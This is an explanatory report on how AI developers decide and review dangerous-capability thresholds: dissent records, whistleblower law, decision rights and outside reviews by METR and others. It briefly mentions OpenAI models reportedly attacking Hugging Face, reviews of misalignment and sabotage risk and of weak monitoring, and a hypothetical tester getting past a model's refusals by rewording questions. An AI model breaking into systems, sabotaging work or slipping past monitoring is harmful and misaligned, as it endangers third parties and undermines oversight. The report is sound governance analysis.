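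Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, reached a similar view when the model came out. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said he did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he thought the process looked flimsy and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

### The survey and the decision rule

If a missed danger is 99 times worse than a needless precaution, Anthropic needed to know whether the chance of danger was above or below 1 percent, and the form's answer options gave employees no way to report that. All 16 employees could have ticked "unlikely" while believing the chance was 30 percent.

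The first answers were far from reassuring by this standard. If the five higher answers each meant at least 50 percent and the other 11 meant zero, the average was at least about 16 percent. If the one answer still unresolved after the follow-up meant 50 percent and the other 15 meant zero, the average would be about 3 percent. Averaging opinions is crude, and someone who misunderstood the question shouldn't count, but even this generous reading stays above 1 percent.

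Two things count in Anthropic's favor. The question allowed for three months of improvements, so it was stricter in that respect than asking what the model could already do. Anthropic also published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after the release, and said it did so because of the uncertainty. It compared this with its treatment of Opus 4.

But the sabotage report also weakens the case for a rule-out. Anthropic already had the required security and was writing most of the required argument, so formally treating the model as above the threshold would have required little more. When D is small, the cut-off is even lower. Anthropic may have declined because its staff really thought the model couldn't do the job and didn't want to apply a label they believed was false. But it could have called the result "not ruled out", as it had with Opus 4, without claiming the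 model had crossed the threshold.

On balance, this looks more like weak reasoning than pretext. Anthropic published the 11–3–2 split, admitted that the rule-out was tenuous and gave METR the questions that exposed the survey's flaws. Motivated rationalization remains possible because the wording, the follow-up and the reporting all favored the convenient answer.

### What changed in later Claude reports

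Anthropic judged some later models by comparing them with a stronger one. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This reasoning is sound if the stronger model is below the threshold and the new one is weaker in the relevant ways. It avoids a separate uncertain judgment for each release, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to every model compared with it.

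Anthropic had also replaced the threshold with one based on whether AI research was moving twice as fast. By August, according to a report on the investment platform Webull, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from "very low" in February. It was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

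Lower confidence is an honest response to worse evidence, but it should eventually change the decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. If Anthropic published the probability at which it would stop ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold, readers could see how much more doubt it would accept.

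### When caution becomes a formality

A developer can also use precaution to look responsible without giving anything up. Calder could announce that it is treating its model as above the threshold, then decide that its existing filters are good enough. D would be zero, and the announcement would be no evidence of whether Calder would accept an answer that went against its interests.

Even when a developer intends real safeguards, outsiders need to check that they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 did not cover its human feedback platforms, where people rate models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had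 not noticed the gap earlier. This looks like a failure to carry out the decision to use the filters, not evidence that the decision was insincere, but for 11 months Anthropic provided less protection than the label implied.

Constant precaution creates a different problem. If Calder treats every model as dangerous, including small ones that can barely answer a biology question, staff can no longer use the label to decide where to concentrate their effort. Filters also block legitimate researchers' harmless questions. In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity. That may well have been correct, but the rating no longer distinguished the most worrying of the three from the least. Anthropic's ASL-3 label still distinguished between models in February 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 remained under the lighter protections.

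A developer may be cautious at one level and lenient at the next. Once it has built the safeguards for the lower level, it has little to lose by calling a model dangerous enough to need them, while the higher level may still require a pause. An outsider should check whether the developer demands equally strong evidence to rule out each level.

Calder can keep its precaution meaningful by attaching conditions to it. When it designates the model in July, it lists the safeguards that will apply and commits to a trial with 2,000 novices by January. It will lift the designation only if the trial rules out a benefit as large as the registered margin of 5 points. If Calder cancels the trial or the result is unclear, the safeguards stay.

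## Recording internal disagreement

A dissent record is a dated written account of who disagreed with a determination, why, and how the people in charge answered. Anthropic published how the 16 employees it surveyed about Opus 4.6 answered, but it only summarized what the five more worried ones had meant. A dissent record would preserve the objections themselves.

### What a useful record contains

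Suppose one of Calder's testers objects to marking the 12 refused questions as wrong. A useful record might look like this.

| Item | Calder's record |
|---|---|
| Claim disputed | The model scored 57 percent, below the cut-off of 60 |
| Evidence | With simple rewording, the model answered 8 of the 12 refused questions and got 7 right. That makes 121 correct out of 200, or 60.5 percent |
| Date | 9 June, two days before the safety committee voted |
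| Answer | Head of testing, 10 June: real users would meet the same refusals |
| Decision | The committee overruled the tester by four votes to one |

Readers can see from this that the head of testing didn't answer the objection. The tester had shown that users could get past the refusals, but the head of testing replied as if they couldn't. Without the tester's evidence beside it, the reply would look sensible. The date matters too, because the committee could still have acted on an objection it received before the vote. An objection written after something has gone wrong may be based largely on hindsight.

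Committee members should write down their own verdicts before discussing them. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the error about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Judging whether a model is dangerous is far harder than comparing lines, so colleagues' opinions are real evidence and deferring to them can be reasonable. Written verdicts at least show how much members agreed before anyone deferred.

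Objectors also need protection from retaliation, and someone with authority should have to reply to them in writing. The full record should then go to the board or an outside reviewer. Otherwise the managers who overruled an objection also decide whether anyone above them hears about it.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared cold would stiffen the rubber seals that kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints. Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch with the seals below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and the forecast was far colder than that.

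NASA officials disputed this advice on a conference call, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private break. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

The engineers had data from only a few cold launches, and a seal had also leaked on a warm day, so an honest manager could have found the evidence inconclusive. But the engineers later testified that, as the discussion went on, they were required to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. Calder's executives would be making the same demand if they told the tester to prove that the model was above the threshold.

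The engineers had objected in time, with evidence, and Thiokol had put its original advice in writing. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about that advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

### Formal dissent at NASA

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers dropped the requests. One engineer wrote an email calling this decision close to irresponsible but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

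NASA later adopted a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or dissent formally. If time permits, both sides of a formal dissent write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. Writing it together makes it harder for either side to misrepresent the other. The dissent then goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's head.

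Before the shuttle flight of July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both voted against launching because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. He explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would create dangerous schedule pressure later. The two objectors agreed that the crew would have a refuge and didn't appeal. Griffin took responsibility for the decision and addressed the actual objection, which is better evidence of good faith than the flight's success, since most launches with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster would succeed.

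### Nuclear regulators and diplomats

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion against an agency position. A three-person panel reviews it, with one member drawn from names the employee proposes. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

In 2013, Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used this process to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that vital equipment could survive shaking from nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion, and he appealed. The public learned of the dispute about a year after he filed, when the Associated Press reported it while the appeal was pending. The NRC later rejected the appeal too. The agency bans retaliation, but its own reviews of the program have found that some staff feared filing would damage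 their careers.

Since 1971, American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel, which lets them bypass their superiors and send a message to the Secretary of State's policy planners, who must give them a substantive reply. The rules forbid reprisals, but they have not always protected dissenters. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a telegram protesting American silence over the Pakistani army's killings, and the Nixon administration removed him from his post. In 2017, when about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said that they should "get with the program" or go.

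In July 2021, diplomats in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly, and it fell the next month. When a House committee demanded the cable in 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. He eventually let lawmakers read it with the signers' names hidden. Blinken had an obvious interest in keeping an embarrassing warning private, but his concern about dissenters was also reasonable.

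Staff at each of these organizations saw a danger and said so, at least to one another. These cases don't show how often a formal channel improves decisions, because investigators and journalists mostly study failures.

### What AI developers offer

Anthropic handles disagreement about a risk assessment separately from reports that the company broke its policy. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), experts draft each Risk Report, and the company gathers internal criticism of the report's methods and gaps. That criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. After making the decision, they pass the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

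Anthropic's policy would have closed the gap that the Challenger commission found, since the people at the top receive the objections. But the policy doesn't require managers to answer each objector in writing or require Anthropic to publish any of the criticism, and the board normally sees the criticism only after the decision. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so many people could notice if the public version leaves out something important.

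Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must investigate, document what it finds, and update the board every quarter, even on reports it couldn't substantiate. It can choose whether to tell the public about a serious confirmed breach.

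In March 2026, Anthropic posted a new version of the detailed rules for such reports, after giving it to staff in February. The new version added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who are unsure, because asking a question is easier than making an accusation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that the rules cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public at the time of AIWI's review.

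The limit matters in a dispute over a threshold. Calder's tester claims only that the committee misread the evidence, not that anyone broke a rule. If the framework lets the committee use its judgment, a compliance investigator could find no violation and close the case without asking whether the judgment was sound.

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns in 2024, as described in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. It published a policy on raising concerns later that year, and its Preparedness Framework directs staff to that policy if they suspect a violation. These channels are mainly for reporting problems, and they don't give outsiders the arguments on each side of a determination.

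Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 comes close to a published dissent on a threshold determination, but it does not include the objectors' reasons in their own words.

### What staff have said about pressure to release

Some of the most specific complaints about release pressure became public through the press. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. Employees said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

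Two months earlier, Jan Leike had resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team and written that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Speaking openly and giving up a senior job make Leike's complaint more credible, but it was about the company's priorities, not a particular determination.

These accounts are good evidence that staff felt rushed in 2024, but weaker evidence that OpenAI misjudged GPT-4o, and they can't show how the company made decisions two years later. A dissent record would have been more useful on the main point because it would have shown which tests staff wanted to run, whether anyone asked for a delay, and who refused.

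OpenAI also had contracts that discouraged departing staff from speaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

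In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Coworkers who can't tell whether it was may decide to keep quiet, even if the company's account is true.

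### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some of these objectors since January 2026. It applies to "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses.

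If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. This makes retaliation easier to prove, though the employee still has to show the connection between the report and the punishment.

The protection is narrow. The danger must pose a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that people will struggle to judge whether a new and uncertain risk meets this test. The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who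 qualifies.

The law also lets a covered employee use the internal channel in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished them. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". Lawsuits by employees are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

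Any employee, covered or not, can report a developer for breaking SB 53, including by failing to follow its own safety framework. Precise criteria therefore protect dissenters as well as inform outsiders. If Calder promised to count refusals as correct and then didn't, the tester could report a breach, but if it promised only to weigh all the evidence, the tester would have to show a catastrophic danger.

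Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect in January 2027. Its protections resemble California's, but METR (2026) notes that a linked change to the state's general whistleblower law does not specify who may receive reports, so it may also protect people who go to the press. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general employment law partly fills this gap because it protects contractors and applies to significant danger to even one person.

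Congress was considering federal protections in August. The strongest bill, from Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without California's casualty threshold. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Outsiders will learn little about any one determination from these laws. Covered employees' reports to California's attorney general are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary, but it can include only anonymous, combined information, so outsiders may learn that employees reported dangers without learning which model they were worried about.

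### How to read silence and dissent

If a developer records no dissent, its staff may have agreed or been afraid to object. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that three people at Calder doubt the determination and a 50 percent chance that nobody does. If each doubter has a 20 percent chance of speaking up, all three stay silent 51 percent of the time, so hearing no dissent should lower the outsider's estimate that there are three doubters only from 50 to 34 percent. If good protections raise each doubter's chance of speaking up to 70 percent, the estimate should fall to under 3 percent. This calculation assumes that the three decide independently whether to speak, but people in one office tend to share the same fears, so silence is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

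Written protections help only if staff know and trust them. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, one employee of an American AI company didn't know its whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Preliminary results also showed that very few insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. One employee's answer doesn't show how common the problem is across the industry, but a developer could survey its own staff anonymously and publish the results.

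If a company records internal dissent and gives it a substantive answer, that is evidence of good faith. Written objections could embarrass the company in court, so a company set on a convenient answer would have reason not to record them. But lawyers may advise an honest company not to record them either, so a missing record doesn't show bad faith. A recorded dissent also doesn't show that the majority was wrong.

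A developer can also fake openness. Calder could appoint one person to object to every release, thank them each time and release the model anyway. An objection made regardless of the evidence provides no information about the model. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. An assigned critic can still find errors, especially if staff are reluctant to volunteer. An outside reviewer can check whether the objections vary with the evidence and whether any has led to another test, a delay or a different rating. Calder could also fill its record with trivial complaints and answer those thoroughly, so the reviewer should ask the objectors whether the record contains their main concern.

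Publication makes it harder to bury a serious objection, but it may also make people less candid. A tester who expects to see their words in a newspaper may soften them or say nothing, while another may write for the newspaper's readers instead of the committee. Calder can reduce both problems by publishing the vote and an unsigned summary approved by the dissenter, and giving the full record to its board and an outside reviewer. On a team of four, colleagues will probably still guess who dissented, so the ban on retaliation has to cover anyone the company suspects of dissenting.

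## Who decides, who reviews and who can overrule

Calder's safety committee overruled its tester by four votes to one. How much weight that vote deserves depends partly on who picked the committee. If the chief executive chose all five members and can replace them next year, the vote adds little to the chief executive's opinion.

Decision rights determine who may set a threshold, run the tests, decide whether a model has crossed it, overrule that decision, amend the rule and publish the reasons. Suppose Calder's chief executive holds all six powers and the model scores 63 percent. The chief executive can raise the cut-off to 70, order another test, reject the committee's finding or leave the score out of the public report. Each step might be reasonable, but the chief executive would bear the consequences of a strict answer and controls every way of avoiding one.

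Other people can influence the decision through advice, review or a veto. An adviser gives an opinion before the decision is made, and the decision-maker may ignore it. A reviewer examines the decision and reports on it but can't change it. Someone with a veto can block it. The two NASA officials who voted against the 2006 shuttle launch were advisers in this sense, since Griffin could launch without their agreement.

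### Who holds each power

| Power | Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it; the board approves it | Safety Advisory Group reviews it; leadership approves it | The company |
| Run the tests | Internal experts | Internal staff, sometimes with outside testers | Internal staff, with outside experts as needed |
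| Make the determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | An internal governance body |
| Overrule it | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions and hear of the rest afterwards | Board can reverse it | No stated rule |
| Amend the rule | Board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No stated rule |
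| Publish the reasons | Anthropic, which must disclose that it made redactions | OpenAI, which may redact or summarize | The company |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination jointly with the chief executive, and also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. So one of the two people who apply a vague phrase also decides what it means. The board and the Trust have a veto only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. A veto makes sense there because a company under pressure can nearly always point to a reckless rival. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role".

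OpenAI defines its leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and members, and can renew the members' one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which, in the framework's words, can't "filibuster". The group's role is therefore advisory, and its members depend on the people they advise for reappointment.

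OpenAI's board has a clearer written power to reverse a determination than Anthropic's board does. Anthropic's board has more control over changes to the rules, but the company has still amended its policy often.

OpenAI also has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls the company. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk. Formally, then, the committee does more than advise. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second of the two who don't, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. Most of the directors would therefore be overruling a company they also help run, though this doesn't show that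 they neglect safety.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. An internal governance body must find the safety argument adequate before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, earning 75 percent on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25 percent, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for internal audit. These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a developer with good unwritten practices would still score badly.

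### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

A company can keep the same formal decision rights and still change who does the work behind a decision. OpenAI (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team in its first framework. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and had divided the team's work among existing teams.

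*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson denying the Financial Times story: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment and later conceded that it should have asked.

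In both accounts, separate senior staff are in charge of different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still form a team. The arrangement could work well, because a cybersecurity specialist who works alongside other cybersecurity researchers may know more about the latest models. It could also weaken the tests if those specialists now answer to managers with launch dates to meet. To find out, an outsider would need to know who writes the reports for the Safety Advisory Group and who sets the writers' pay and priorities.

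OpenAI gave Astra its two strict cybersecurity ratings after the reported change, so the change did not prevent strict decisions. But the evidence about Astra was so strong that almost any decision-making arrangement should have produced those ratings. A borderline model would be a better test of the change's effect.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best causal evidence that decision rights matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers.

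Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

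Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Factories responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

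The auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking at once, so they could not determine how much each contributed.

### How far Gujarat resembles AI

An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator and can dismiss it is in much the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old system. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason not to annoy the developer if it depends on the developer for access to unreleased models.

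The comparison is weaker in other respects. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but nobody can measure "meaningful help to a novice" so directly. Gujarat's regulator could punish factories, whereas most reviewers of AI determinations can only publish their findings. Random assignment would also often repeat the same pairings, because there are only a few leading developers and a few groups able to evaluate them.

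Many of Gujarat's auditors probably also knew they were reporting false numbers, since their readings clustered so neatly under the limit. Central payment removes a reason to lie, but it may do less to reduce sincere bias. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, a fixed fee did not significantly reduce that bias.

Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. Suppose an outside body gives each of Calder's tests a one-in-five chance of being rerun, and chooses the tests only after Calder has submitted its results. If Calder's staff had slanted three results, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of those tests was rerun. For the check to work, the staff would have to keep the model version, prompts and grading rules, and those records would help honest reviewers too. A rerun can't show whether Calder chose the right test or drew the right conclusion from it.

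### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review when these conditions aren't met.

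Under the first condition, if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, that mistake also removes the automatic review that might have caught it. Only the Trust could then require a review.

Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

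The reviewer receives the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments must cover whether the report's reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material it kept from the public. The reviewer cannot veto the decision, and the review normally comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided. Anthropic has written that it would like future outside reviews to be completed before the board's review.

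Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check could show that the right people signed a Risk Report on time, but not whether the report was correct.

### METR's reviews in 2026

METR, which examined Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, has done much of this outside work. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences, so readers could see which of its opinions had changed.

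METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring, on the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A statement like this helps readers who can't see the redactions, as long as they trust METR.

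In October, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed to the work before Anthropic improved its terms for outsiders, so Anthropic could still veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions. During its review, METR adjusted some wording and part of its method but changed none of its conclusions.

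Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

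Anthropic deserves some credit for letting this appear, because a company determined to suppress criticism could have stopped it. But a veto can have an effect even when it isn't used, because reviewers may soften a draft before the company sees it. And if a company did block a review, outsiders might never learn of it. Nobody can tell from the published reviews how often either happens.

METR went further in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not. METR had seen the private report and extensive other internal data, and it directly disagreed with a threshold determination. "Plausible" is a cautious word, so the finding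 doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, but it does show that a well-informed outsider didn't think the evidence ruled out a crossing.

### Evaluators inside the building

On 15 October, a few days before METR published the first of its two autumn reviews, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team, and encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, according to the Chinese technology report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

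Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication. It can still demand redactions, but only in narrow categories that it sets in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For METR's November review, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

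Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company rated a model too leniently, because publishing that finding doesn't help an attacker.

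In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in models; Goodfire, which analyzes their inner workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in the most detail.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR team inside Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
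|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks |
| Can the developer block publication? | Yes | No | Yes, for results on internal-only models |
| What can it redact? | Anything | Narrow categories set in advance | It can request redaction of non-public information |

The restriction on internal-only models is serious because Transluce couldn't publish its results on a model like the one that led the break-in at Hugging Face. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has some power over OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

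OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member in advance and can screen for conflicts of interest. Its protocols for the program also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's case shows why these matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares the work to contracting. The arrangement may well improve safety, but it is closer to advice than to independent review.

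Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that staff had rerun a test until the score looked better, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence from the records to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to reveal how it reached a decision.

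Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter someone with a complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

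The assessors' announced work also concerns alignment and monitoring, not whether OpenAI rated a model correctly under its Preparedness Framework. Even if all four groups produced a good report, a determination like Astra's would still lack an independent check.

### Access, dependence and delay

Developers can reasonably object that outsiders lack context. A reviewer who sees one alarming transcript may not know that staff fixed the fault the next day. Embedding evaluators in the company is meant to solve this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that it allows deeper and more flexible assessments because many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. It recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate disputes. METR's autumn reviews offer some evidence that greater access helps. METR gave a best guess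 about misalignment when it had only the internal report, but could challenge a specific determination when it had much more data. But the reviews covered different risks, so access may not explain the whole difference.

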